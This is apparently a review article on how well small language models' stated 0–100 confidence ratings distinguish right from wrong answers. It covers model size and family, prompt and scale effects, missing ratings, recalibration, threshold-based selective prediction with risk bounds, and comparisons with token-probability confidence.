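The best results for small models come from those that write out their reasoning before they answer. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) asked seven reasoning models for an answer and a percentage confidence. The four open models were Alibaba's Qwen3 at 4B and 14B, and GPT-oss at 20B and 120B. The multiple-choice questions were harder than Shen's and came from BBH (a mixture of reasoning puzzles), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with ten options).

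| Model | BBH | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.785 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.778 | 0.727 | 0.826 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.832 | 0.835 | 0.848 |

The larger model had the higher AUROC in all six within-family comparisons, which is the most consistent evidence for an effect of size in any of these studies. But each AUROC comes from at most 300 answers, and the gap of 0.02 between the two Qwen3 models on GPQA-Diamond is too small to be evidence by itself. Their MMLU-Pro comparison is also uneven, because 296 of the 14B model's 300 answers were usable but only 225 of the 4B model's. The atlas found almost no difference between the two GPT-oss models (0.793 and 0.800), though the larger model's figure covers only the third of questions on which it gave a rating.

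Qwen3 4B has an average AUROC of 0.65 over the three question sets, about the same as Qwen2.5 14B in Shen's study, with less than a third of the parameters. Reasoning may be the cause. The atlas has a cleaner comparison between two versions of the much larger Qwen3 80B that share a base model. The reasoning version scored 0.745 and the ordinary one 0.637. But BBH and MMLU-Pro mix easy and hard topics, which can raise AUROC even if the ratings depend only on the topic. Settling how much reasoning contributes in the 4B model would require testing it on the same questions with reasoning on and off.

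Size also makes a difference in models that answer questions about images. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (July 2026) compared two sizes in the same compressed format and reports an AUROC for stated confidence of 0.61 at 2B and 0.69 at 7B. However, the parser found a rating in only 64% of the smaller model's outputs.

There seem to be no published AUROCs for the written 0–100 ratings of small models released in 2026. The available AUROCs are for confidence taken from token probabilities. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, showed each model its own answer, asked whether it was a good one, and measured the probability of "Yes". On MMLU, the AUROC was 0.67 for Mistral's Ministral 3 3B, 0.67 for Google's Gemma 4 E4B and 0.66 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, although accuracy rose from 35% to 48% across the three. On TruthfulQA, the 3B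 model's AUROC was only 0.57, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 for the other two. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports three AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.62 for Gemma 4 12B's answer probabilities on medical questions, but their intervals are wide and all include chance.

These scores are not reliable estimates of how well the same models' stated confidence would work. GPT-oss-120B scored between 0.50 and 0.51 on all three of Kapikiran and colleagues' question sets with their method, but its written ratings separate right answers from wrong ones well in both the atlas and Pandey and colleagues' tests.

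### Do families differ at the same size?

Below 2 billion parameters, no family in Shen's study is clearly above chance. At 3B to 4B, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 are within 0.01 of each other on both question sets. Llama 3.2 3B is lower, but the difference is clear only on TruthfulQA.

At 7B to 8B, Qwen2.5 leads Llama 3.1 by 0.04 on the science questions and 0.06 on TruthfulQA. Either gap could be noise, though the fact that both favor Qwen2.5 is some evidence of a real difference. Qwen2.5 7B is also much more accurate, so the two models differ in capability.

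Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 3 12B are better matched, with 91.8% and 89.2% of the science questions answered correctly. Their AUROCs were 0.655 and 0.509. That gap is too large to be chance, and the differences in size and accuracy can't explain much of it. It presumably comes from how the developers trained the two models, but Shen doesn't investigate the cause.

Other measures of confidence also differ between families at similar sizes. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models check their own answers instead of rating them. On ARC-Challenge, a 7B Qwen model reached an AUROC of 0.88, while DeepSeek's distilled 8B model scored 0.49. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) had models state confidence from 0 to 100 and calculated the M-ratio, which is meant to adjust for accuracy. Llama 3 8B scored 0.71, between two much larger Qwen3 models (0.62 for 30B and 0.78 for 235B).

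Model families differ, but it is much less clear that one family is better than another in general. Llama 3.1 8B is close to chance in Shen's study but had the highest AUROC (0.683) of the seven models in Cacioli's trivia test. On TruthfulQA, Gemma 3 12B is slightly ahead of Qwen2.5 14B.

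## How much depends on the prompt, the rating scale and the question format?

The AUROC of Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence was 0.683 when the model had to supply its own answers to trivia questions, but only 0.538 and 0.519 on Shen's two sets of multiple-choice questions. Kim and Kang also found higher AUROCs than Shen, with an average of 0.702 for five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each tested on four question sets. In Shen's tests, the two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters scored between 0.519 and 0.581.

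### A best guess and a probability

Kim and Kang followed the prompt style of Tian and colleagues, in which the model writes its best guess as a short answer after the label "Guess:" and the probability that it is correct, from 0.0 to 1.0, after "Probability:". They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (school science), all 817 from TruthfulQA and 1,155 from four MMLU subjects. SciQ and MMLU are multiple-choice sets, but in the main test the models did not see the options. A program marked an answer right if it matched a reference answer, or if either text contained the other.

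The paper doesn't break the AUROC down by model or question set. It gives more detailed figures for three of the models, whose AUROC also averages about 0.70. For these three, the table shows the average rating of right answers and then of wrong ones, converted to a 0–100 scale.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.0 / 79.6 | 87.6 / 82.5 | 77.5 / 65.5 | 84.3 / 77.8 |
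| Mistral 7B | 95.7 / 83.8 | 97.0 / 89.4 | 92.2 / 78.0 | 92.4 / 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.8 / 81.0 | 94.2 / 86.1 | 85.0 / 76.6 | 92.5 / 83.2 |

Right answers have a higher average confidence than wrong ones in all twelve cases, by 5 to 14 points. The AUROC also depends on how much the ratings vary within each group. A 5-point gap separates right answers from wrong ones well if the ratings vary by 3 points, but badly if they vary by 20.

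All three models also took Cacioli's trivia test, which used questions from the same TriviaQA collection. About nine in ten ratings across the seven models in that test were 95 or higher. In Kim and Kang's test, the three models' average ratings for wrong trivia answers were between 80 and 84, so at least a tenth of those answers must have had ratings below 95, and probably far more did. The same models can evidently give lower ratings when asked differently.

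### Which explanation fits?

The gap for Llama 3.1 8B is too large to be sampling error, but open questions didn't produce better ratings for Qwen2.5 3B, which scored 0.527 on Cacioli's open trivia and 0.554 and 0.537 on Shen's multiple-choice questions. Its trivia ratings hardly varied, so Cacioli's short prompt may have hidden any benefit from the open format.

Lucky guesses among the given options explain little of the gap. If Llama 3.1 8B either knew each answer or guessed blindly, its AUROC could still have reached 0.95 on the science questions and 0.84 on TruthfulQA, given its accuracy. Low accuracy is therefore the only explanation that the published figures nearly rule out for this model.

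The mix of questions is harder to rule out. Kim and Kang calculated an AUROC for each question set and averaged the results, so a difference in difficulty between trivia and science can't have raised their average of 0.702. Differences in difficulty within a set could have raised it, and trivia questions range from famous facts to very obscure ones. Shen's science questions may offer fewer clues to how hard they are.

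The studies differed in their prompts, answer formats, questions, marking of answers and model compression, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of showing the answer options. To do that, a researcher would give the same model the same questions with and without the options and keep the confidence request the same. Kim and Kang came close in a separate run on SciQ and MMLU, where they showed the models all four options and asked for a letter and a confidence rating. They used the run to compare ways of measuring token confidence, and didn't publish the AUROC of the stated ratings. That AUROC would be the most useful missing number on this question, and anyone with the outputs could calculate it in a few minutes.

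### Rating the question more than the answer

Another experiment by Kim and Kang suggests why options might hurt. They inserted an answer after "Guess:", as though the model had written it, and let the model generate only the probability. The inserted answer was the reference answer, a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, or, if there was no such wrong answer, the reference answer to a different question. This last kind is usually absurd, such as "1066" for a question about a river.

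| Answer after "Guess:" | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The model's own, right | 90.8 |
| The model's own, wrong | 80.7 |
| Supplied reference answer | 85.0 |
| Supplied plausible wrong answer | 78.3 |
| Supplied answer to another question | 24.0 |

The models easily rejected the absurd answers but barely distinguished the reference answer from a plausible wrong one. Across 7,191 pairs of answers to the same question, the reference answer was rated only 3.1 points higher on average. Its rating was higher in 29.3% of pairs, tied in 46.8% and lower in 23.9%. If each tie counts as half a win, as in AUROC, the reference answer wins 52.7% of the time, very close to the 50% expected by chance.

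The models' ratings of their own right and wrong answers differ by more, about 9 points on average within a question set. Those answers belong to different questions, so the separation in ordinary use probably comes largely from the models giving lower ratings to questions they find hard, and less from recognising that a particular answer is wrong. The ratings are still useful for deciding what to check, but a respectable AUROC is weak evidence that a model can inspect an answer and spot the error.

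The 7,191 pairs include many questions whose answers the model doesn't know, and it can't be expected to recognise the right answer to those. When Kim and Kang looked only at questions the models had first got wrong, the reference answer got almost exactly the same average rating as the model's own mistake. This is unsurprising, since a model that could recognise the right answer might well have given it in the first place. A fairer test would use only the questions a model had answered correctly and check whether it rates another model's wrong answer lower.

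Some of the wrong answers might also have been acceptable but missed by the marking program. Kim and Kang removed 38 such cases by hand. They also repeated the comparison on 223 wrong answers that exactly matched one of the question's listed wrong options. The reference answer led by 5.1 points (interval 0.9 to 9.4), so the difference is real but small.

The ratings depended more on how an answer was worded than on whether it was right. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and Kim and Kang compared the first form on the list with the standard one. Where the two differed, the standard form got a rating 9.6 points higher, even though both were right. Putting a model's own answer back after "Guess:" left 97.5% of the ratings unchanged, so the artificial set-up doesn't explain the difference. Qwen2.5 14B separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than the smaller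 models did, with average ratings of 79.9 for reference answers and 70.5 for plausible wrong ones.

These results suggest an explanation, though nobody has tested it directly. On an open question, a model that doesn't know the answer may write one that fits the question badly, and it gives such answers low ratings. On a multiple-choice question, every option fits, so the clumsy guesses that the model would have rated 24 don't occur. The wrong options are all plausible, and the models' ratings barely separate plausible wrong answers from right ones.

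### Rewording the request

The clearest test of wording alone in small models is Shen's reworded TruthfulQA prompt. With the new wording, Qwen2.5 14B's AUROC fell and Gemma 3 1B's rose, each by at least about 0.05, which nearly erased Qwen's lead. Effects of that size could account for perhaps a third of the gap between Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC on trivia and on multiple choice.

Yang and colleagues tried 17 prompting methods, though mostly on larger models, and Cacioli applied the corrected validity screen to the resulting ratings. With a cut point of 90, it labelled 19% of signals Invalid under one method and 60% under another.

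That is a large effect on the verdict, but it may exaggerate the effect on separation. Suppose one prompt makes a model rate every answer either 100 or 92, and a second prompt turns the 100s into 95s and the 92s into 85s. Both prompts rank the answers in the same order, so the AUROC is the same. At a cut point of 90, all the ratings from the first prompt count as high confidence, and the screen labels them Invalid if there are enough errors, while the ratings from the second may pass. Some of the range from 19% to 60% presumably comes from prompts that move ratings across 90 without reordering the answers. This distinction doesn't matter to someone whose system uses a threshold of 90, because changing the prompt can turn a working filter into one that lets every answer through.

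Showing the model its answer before asking for a rating may also help. Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.65 when Kumaran and colleagues did this and offered ten verbal categories, against about 0.58 in both of Shen's tests. The questions also differed, so we can't attribute the difference to the prompt alone.

### Does a different scale help?

The 0–100 scale offers 101 ratings, but models use few of them. Dai and Wang counted between 15 and 28 distinct values per model, most of them multiples of five. They then tested whether a different scale would produce better ratings. They changed only the numbers in the prompt, which always described the bottom of the scale as no confidence and the top as absolute certainty.

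The study's six main models are all large: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two versions of Llama 4, and Qwen3 at 30 and 235 billion parameters. The one small model, Llama 3 8B, appears only in the comparison of scales that start at 0.

| Scale | Llama 3 8B, meta-d′ | Llama 3 8B, M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| 0–10 | 1.35 | 0.70 |
| 0–20 | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| 0–50 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| 0–100 | 1.40 | 0.71 |

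The 0–20 scale was best for all seven models, but the gain over 0–100 is modest. If the ratings followed the bell curves of signal detection theory, a rise in meta-d′ from 1.40 to 1.48 would correspond to an AUROC increase of only about 0.01.

A 0–20 scale has 21 steps, the same as the number of multiples of five from 0 to 100, so a model that already rates in fives gains no resolution from it. Any benefit would have to come from reducing the model's tendency to repeat a few numbers, and Dai and Wang have some evidence for this. In the two models whose token probabilities they examined, multiples of five accounted for 92% to 94% of the probability among the leading tokens on the 0–100 scale and 67% to 70% on the 0–20 scale.

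Other changes to the scale made the ratings worse. When the lowest permitted rating was 60, the models did not spread their ratings over the remaining range. The middle 90% of Qwen3 30B's ratings spanned only about 3% of the scale, and its M-ratio fell from 0.62 to 0.43. On a scale from 3 to 38, about a fifth of Qwen3 30B's ratings were clearly outside the permitted range, and all six models still preferred multiples of five. A model that could express degrees of certainty on any scale should not have these problems.

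However, there are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. Dai and Wang calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness, and Cacioli showed that this construction is uninformative for open questions. Their calculation also requires a cut point, which falls differently on different scales. On the 0–5 scale, for example, only one rating lies above 90% of the range.

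A more serious problem is that some of the published figures contradict each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68.4% of its answers exactly 100. It was right on 79% of those and on 78% of all its answers, so a rating of 100 was nearly as common on wrong answers as on right ones. Let *H* be the share of right answers rated 100 and *F* the share of wrong answers rated 100. Even if every lower rating were perfectly placed, ties at the top would limit the result:

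maximum AUROC = (1 − *F*) + ½*HF*

Calculating this limit for each of the three question sets and averaging gives about 0.62, but the paper reports an AUROC of 0.79. Qwen3 30B's 0.74 also exceeds its limit of about 0.69. The accuracies are odd too. GPT-5.2 gets only 78% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The 0–20 scale takes little effort to try and is worth testing on one's own model, but until someone explains these figures, there is very little evidence for it in small models.

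Two other studies compared a 0–1 scale with a 0–100 scale in small models. Kim and Kang reran three models with whole numbers from 0 to 100, and their conclusions about token confidence held. They give no AUROC for those ratings either, so the 0.702 applies to ratings between 0 and 1. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for both a decimal and a percentage on MMLU-Pro. All five were heavily overconfident either way, and for four of them the change of wording and scale moved the result by less than 10 points. This comparison concerns how high the ratings are, so it doesn't show whether either scale is better at giving right answers higher ratings than wrong ones.

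### When the rating is missing

A reworded prompt can also stop a model from giving a usable rating. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested their models on 500 examples from each of five data sets, using five versions of the task prompt, and asked for confidence in a follow-up request. With a version that only paraphrased the task, almost none of Mistral 7B's replies could be parsed on three of the data sets.

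| Data set | Task | Mistral 7B's parse rate | Ratings out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive or negative? | 0.2% | 1 |
| AG News | What is a news item about? | 0.6% | 3 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 4.6% | 23 |

With three of the other prompt versions, the same model passed Karmakar and Chatterjee's minimum parse rate of 80% in 12 of 15 cases. They warn that averaging all these cases gives a parse rate of 60% to 70%, which looks mediocre but usable and hides that one prompt failed almost completely. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not fix the problem, although it changed some of the cases that fell short.

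Researchers usually drop answers without a rating, which is harmless if the ratings are missing at random, but often they aren't. In the earlier example of 500 answers with an AUROC of 0.565, suppose the parser fails on 12 of the 23 answers rated 80, perhaps because the model wrote "fairly sure" instead of a number. Four of those 12 answers are right and eight are wrong. The parse rate is still 97.6%, but the AUROC falls to 0.533, which cuts its margin above chance by about half. When the result depends on so few ratings, requiring a parse rate of at least 80% does little to prevent this bias.

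Filling the gaps with a default value causes different trouble. Let *m*<sub>R</sub> be the share of right answers with no rating, *m*<sub>W</sub> the share of wrong answers with no rating, and *A* the AUROC of the genuine ratings. If the default is lower than every genuine rating, counting the pairs gives:

AUROC = ½ + ½(*m*<sub>W</sub> − *m*<sub>R</sub>) + (1 − *m*<sub>R</sub>)(1 − *m*<sub>W</sub>)(*A* − ½)

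The last term shrinks the genuine separation, because a pair contributes to it only if both answers have real ratings. In Cacioli's atlas, GPT-oss-120B had 980 filler ratings, and only about 35% of its ratings were real. If ratings were missing equally often on right and wrong answers, about 12% of pairs (0.35 squared) would have two real ratings, and the genuine AUROC of 0.800 would shrink to 0.536. Cacioli first reported 0.530. The near match suggests that the missing ratings had little to do with whether the answers were right, which makes the 0.800 slightly more credible.

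The middle term can raise or lower the AUROC. In the seven-model trivia test, ratings were missing for 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones. At those rates, a low default would have turned a true AUROC of 0.60 into 0.53. Now suppose a model's ratings are pure noise, but it omits them on 40% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones. With a low default, its AUROC would be 0.65. A user could treat a missing rating as a warning, but it would be a mistake to report 0.65 for the ratings, since only their absence is informative. Publishing the parse rate separately for right and wrong answers is enough to reveal either distortion.

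A parser can misread the answer as well as the rating. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked their models to reason before answering ARC-Challenge questions, but their parser still took the first character of the output as the answer. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy appeared to drop from 75.1% to 9.8%, because its outputs now began with words such as "Let" or "The". When a second parser searched the same outputs for a final answer, the measured accuracy was 71.2%. Confidence ratings compared with the first parser's marks would have looked nearly useless, since most of the answers it marked wrong were right.

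## Is the separation strong enough to decide which answers to trust?

The simplest way to use confidence ratings is to have a system accept every answer rated at or above a threshold and pass the rest to a person. This is selective prediction, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) traces to C. K. Chow's analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections. Coverage is the share of answers the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

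Discarding a small model's answers when its stated confidence falls below a threshold usually removes few errors. If the error rate among the remaining answers is acceptable, that is mostly because the model was already accurate.

### From 80% to 82%

In the earlier 500-answer example, accepting only answers rated 100 leaves 477 answers, of which 392 are right. Coverage is 95.4% and risk is 17.8%. With an AUROC of 0.565, this filtering raises accuracy from 80% to 82.2%. The user can't set a stricter threshold because 100 is the highest rating.

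The second model with an AUROC of 0.565 stated a confidence of 100 for 55% of its right answers and 42% of its wrong ones. The same threshold accepts 262 of its answers and raises accuracy by another two points, to 84.0%, but rejects nearly half of the answers.

The gain depends on how much more often the threshold accepts right answers than wrong ones. If *H* is the share of right answers it accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones, then:

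odds of being right after the threshold = odds before × *H*/*F*

The first model gave 400 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so its odds of being right start at 4 to 1. Its *H*/*F* is 0.98/0.85, or 1.15, which raises the odds to 4.6 to 1. A user who can tolerate a 10% risk of error needs odds of 9 to 1, which would take an *H*/*F* of 2.25. Perfect ratings would let that user accept 444 of the 500 answers (all 400 right ones and 44 wrong ones), but no threshold on the model's actual ratings meets the 10% limit.

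If a model is right only half the time, it must accept right answers at nine times the rate of wrong ones (*H*/*F* = 9) to keep errors to 10% of the answers accepted, so a fairly good AUROC may not be enough. In Kim and Kang's tests of 7–9B models, the ratings had an average AUROC of 0.702, but the models were right less than half the time in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of answers accepted), 44.4% of the accepted answers were wrong.

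### Recalibration leaves the choices unchanged

A risk–coverage curve shows the risk at each level of coverage a threshold can produce. Shen proves that recalibration can't change this curve if it keeps different ratings different and in the same order. Under the same condition, it can't change AUROC either.

In the 500-answer example, recalibration turned ratings of 100 into 82 and ratings of 80 into 35. Accepting answers with a new rating of 82 or more means accepting exactly those that were rated 100 before. Old and new thresholds match one to one in this way, so the user chooses among the same sets of answers. Coverage and risk depend only on which answers are accepted, so recalibration doesn't change the combinations of coverage and risk available to the user.

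*VERDICT* (2026) compared results before and after recalibration on a visual data-extraction system and found them identical in 399 of 400 comparisons. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, recalibrated the token probabilities of six language models used as content moderators. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but the order of the answers did not change.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) shows how little recalibration can help a model that rates every answer 90 and is right 80% of the time. Changing each rating to 80 lowers the average squared error only from 0.17 to 0.16.

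Recalibration makes a threshold easier to interpret. If ratings are perfectly calibrated, accepting only answers rated 80 or more keeps the error rate among them at or below 20% (Luo, Wu and colleagues, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, 2026). Raw ratings don't work this way. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), a threshold of 70 kept 75% of a GPT-oss model's maths answers, but only 59% of those were right. The ratings did separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.721, but a user who took 70 literally would have expected at most 30% of the accepted answers to be wrong, rather than 41%.

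Recalibrating requires questions with known answers, and a user who has those can instead measure the risk at each raw confidence threshold and choose a threshold. *VERDICT* makes this point about its own recalibration, which it describes as a convenience.

### Why temperature scaling fails on weak models

Temperature scaling is a popular recalibration method with a single adjustable number, *T*. (It has nothing to do with the temperature used in sampling.) It converts a rating *c*, written as a proportion, to log-odds, divides by *T* and converts back:

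new rating = σ(log(*c*/(1 − *c*))/*T*)

Here σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. A large *T* pulls ratings towards 50. A rating of 90 becomes about 55 when *T* is 10 and 50.5 when *T* is 100.

No value of *T* can move a rating from above 50% to below it, because a rating above 50% has positive log-odds and dividing them by a positive *T* leaves them positive. If all of a model's ratings are above 50% but its accuracy is below 50%, its average rating will stay above 50% whatever *T* is, so its calibration error (ECE) must be larger than 50% minus its accuracy.

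Small models often meet these conditions. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set in Shen's study, the best *T* was 100, the highest value allowed. Qwen2.5 0.5B got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so its ECE could not go below 0.276, and temperature scaling brought it to 0.283. Shen reports that all eight came within one percentage point of the predicted limit. When the limit is calculated as one half minus the published accuracy, this holds for five of them. The other three are 1.5 to 3 points above it, perhaps because ratings of almost exactly 100 stay noticeably above 50 even when *T* is 100.

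Platt scaling avoids the problem by multiplying the log-odds by one fitted number and then adding another, which can push ratings below 50. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it reduced Gemma 3 1B's ECE from 0.687 to 0.030, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.262. But the model was right 25.5% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.516. Since the new ratings are well calibrated, nearly all of them are presumably close to 25, so users can see that the model is usually wrong but can't use the ratings to choose among its answers.

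### What 200 labelled questions can guarantee

A low error rate on a test might just be luck, so Shen used 200 questions with known answers from each set to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate.

For a given threshold, the user counts the accepted answers and the errors among them. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest true risk that would still give at least a 5% chance of so few errors. If a threshold accepts all 200 answers and 30 are wrong, the observed risk is 15% and the bound is just under 20%. One more error would put the bound above 20%.

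Trying more thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck, so Shen divides the allowed 5% chance by the number of thresholds tried. With twenty thresholds, a 20% risk budget allows at most 24 errors in 200 (12%). A 10% budget allows 12 errors with one threshold but only 8 with twenty. The procedure picks the lowest threshold whose risk bound is within the budget. If none qualifies, the system passes every question to a person.

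The guarantee assumes that the 200 questions and the questions the system will face are random draws from the same source. It also covers only the average risk, so a user who asks mostly hard questions may see many more errors.

### The three cases that passed

Three of the 22 combinations qualified at a 20% budget. The table compares the risk on the test questions with the error rate if the system had accepted every answer.

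| Model and questions | Coverage | Risk | Error rate with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

Both science results come mainly from high accuracy. The 14B model's threshold sent about three of 1,271 questions to a person, and the 7B model's sent about 85. The 7B model had answered roughly 26 of those 85 wrong, but accepting all its answers would also have kept the risk well below 20%.

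TruthfulQA was the only dataset where the threshold brought the error rate from above the budget to below it. The threshold accepted about 269 answers, 38 of them wrong, and left 348 for a person to check. About 94 of those 348 were wrong, so nearly three-quarters of the answers the person checked were right. This is useful if errors are serious and answers are easy to check, but it is much less automation than a reader would expect from a coverage of 99.8%.

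Chance also affects which models qualify. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the science questions right, more than Qwen2.5 7B, but did not qualify. At that accuracy it would average about 22 errors in 200 questions, close to the limit of 24 for twenty thresholds. A slightly unlucky set of 200 questions could have disqualified it.

None of the 22 combinations qualified at a 10% budget. This is unsurprising for most of the models, whose answers were wrong far more than 10% of the time. Qwen2.5 14B's failure on the science questions has more to do with the small size of the labelled set. Its observed risk of 8.1% would satisfy a 10% budget with roughly 700 accepted questions and one fixed threshold, or with about 2,000 accepted questions and twenty thresholds.

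Wang and colleagues used the same kind of guarantee on Qwen3 8B after training it to state better-calibrated confidence. On maths questions similar to the training questions, their five training methods gave coverage of 17.7% to 86.4% at a 20% budget. On other kinds of questions all five gave zero, although the thresholds came from labelled questions of those kinds. Perfect ratings would have allowed 54.5%. (An extra fine-tuning stage that changes the ranking itself did better.)

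### Moving a threshold to new questions

Shen also took thresholds chosen for a 20% budget on the science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models tested went over the budget.

| Model | Coverage on TruthfulQA | Risk | Error rate with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 49.3% |
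| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 32.9% |

Four of the models still gave high confidence ratings to their answers on harder questions, so the old threshold accepted nearly all of those answers. Llama 3.1 8B's accepted answers were slightly less accurate than its answers overall.

Shen then recalibrated the ratings separately for each set of questions. Recalibration can't improve the risk–coverage curve, but it can move a fixed threshold to a better point on the curve. Gemma 3 12B's coverage fell to 34.8% and its risk to 20.9%, close to the budget. Llama 3.1 8B's risk stayed near 50%, because its ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

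Thresholds can also fail when the topic stays the same but the prompt changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds on token probabilities, not stated ratings, to keep risk within 10% for three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge. For Qwen3 4B, a threshold chosen with an ordinary prompt gave a risk of 20.3% when a new prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A more formal prompt gave 7.8%, which is within the limit. It is hard to know in advance which changes of wording will matter.

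In another test, the thresholds came from equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the test questions were hard. Qwen3 4B went over the budget in 47% of 500 random splits of the data. This could have exaggerated the failure, because the test defined difficulty by the model's own token probabilities, which the threshold also used. But the figure was still 31% when another model's scores defined difficulty.

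Even with an unchanged mix, Qwen3 4B exceeded the budget in 11% of splits instead of the intended 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labelled questions, but a more likely cause is that they chose among 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried. Random variation in the test questions would also add to the excess.

Some thresholds do transfer to similar material. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) chose thresholds on one set of long factual texts, and the risk on another set stayed broadly in line with the targets. The two sets were much more alike than school science and common misconceptions, so the result doesn't contradict Shen's, but it does suggest that users don't need to choose new thresholds for every small change in the material.

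### What to check first

A user should begin by collecting confidence ratings on questions from the real task, with the exact model and prompt they plan to deploy, because published AUROCs are a poor substitute.

The next step is to set the threshold before looking at the results, as Cacioli recommends for the validity screen. A user who wants to use the data to choose the threshold needs a correction like Shen's, which requires more labelled questions.

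The sample must also contain enough errors. A model that is right 90% of the time makes about ten errors on a hundred questions, well short of the 35 to 139 that the validity screen requires. Even if none of the accepted answers are wrong, a 10% error budget requires at least 29 of them when testing one threshold and 57 when testing twenty.

The answers used to set a threshold need careful marking. When Salem and colleagues deliberately reversed 10% of the marks used to set Qwen3 4B's threshold, average coverage fell from 84.9% to 8.5%. Such errors make a usable model look unsafe. If a marking program accepts wrong answers as correct, the measured risk will be too low and the model will look safer than it is.

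After these checks, the user can compare the error rate among answers rated above the threshold with the model's overall error rate. If the two are nearly equal, the ratings add almost no information about which answers are right, and the user should decide whether to trust the answers based on the model's accuracy alone.

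## Does the model hold information about its errors that the stated number leaves out?

Anyone who runs a small model on their own machine can read its token probabilities as well as its stated ratings. The probabilities often separate right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings do, and several researchers conclude that the model holds information about its errors that the ratings leave out. In the best-matched test of small models, the ratings leave out only a modest amount. The ratings even separate right answers from wrong ones better than the probabilities do when the probabilities come from a different prompt.

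### Token confidence on 5,000 trivia questions

Cacioli measured token confidence in four models on 5,000 TriviaQA questions by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer. In July 2026 he corrected the program that marked the answers and recalculated the results.

| Model | Accuracy, old marks | Accuracy, corrected | AUROC, old marks | AUROC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.831 | 0.833 |
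| Mistral 7B | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.855 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.747 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.839 | 0.847 |

The correction changed which answers counted as right but not the token probabilities. The new program also accepts any answer that contains an accepted name as an unbroken run of words. This changed the figures most for Mistral 7B, which gave the longest answers. Under the old marking, confidence had seemed more informative in less accurate models, but Cacioli has now dropped that claim.

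These AUROCs are high enough to be useful. If Llama 3 8B answers only the half of the questions where its token confidence is highest, its accuracy rises from 58.4% to 82.8%. For Gemma 2 9B, it rises from 62.7% to 80.1%.

Cacioli's 524-question test of stated confidence also included the three instruction-tuned models. The highest AUROC among all seven models in that test was 0.683, which is below every AUROC in the table. But the two studies scored different answers. The token study sampled answers at a temperature of 1 and recorded no ratings, while the 524-question study used greedy decoding and a prompt that asked for a rating. The studies may also have used different marking programs. The difference between their AUROCs therefore doesn't measure what the ratings leave out.

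Part of the gap would appear even if a model's ratings came straight from its token probabilities. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and its token confidence has an AUROC of 0.80 and is normally distributed for right answers and for wrong ones, as in signal detection theory. Suppose also that it gives a rating of 80 to the 5% of answers with the lowest token confidence and 100 to all the others. The AUROC of these ratings is only about 0.55, because in nearly nine in ten pairs of a right and a wrong answer, both get the same rating. Ratings that are almost always 100 can therefore have an AUROC close to chance even when they are based on a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones well.

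### The same answers under different prompts

Kim and Kang compared the two kinds of confidence on identical answers. In each of their 20 combinations of model and question set, they kept the answer, its stated rating and its mark fixed. They then placed the answer after several different texts and calculated the geometric mean of its token probabilities each time. (This ranks answers in the same order as an average of log-probabilities.)

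| Confidence measure | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence after the bare question, with "Answer:" in the user's turn | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the bare question, with "Answer:" opening the model's turn | 0.549 |
| Token confidence after an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability | 0.757 |
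| Stated confidence | 0.702 |

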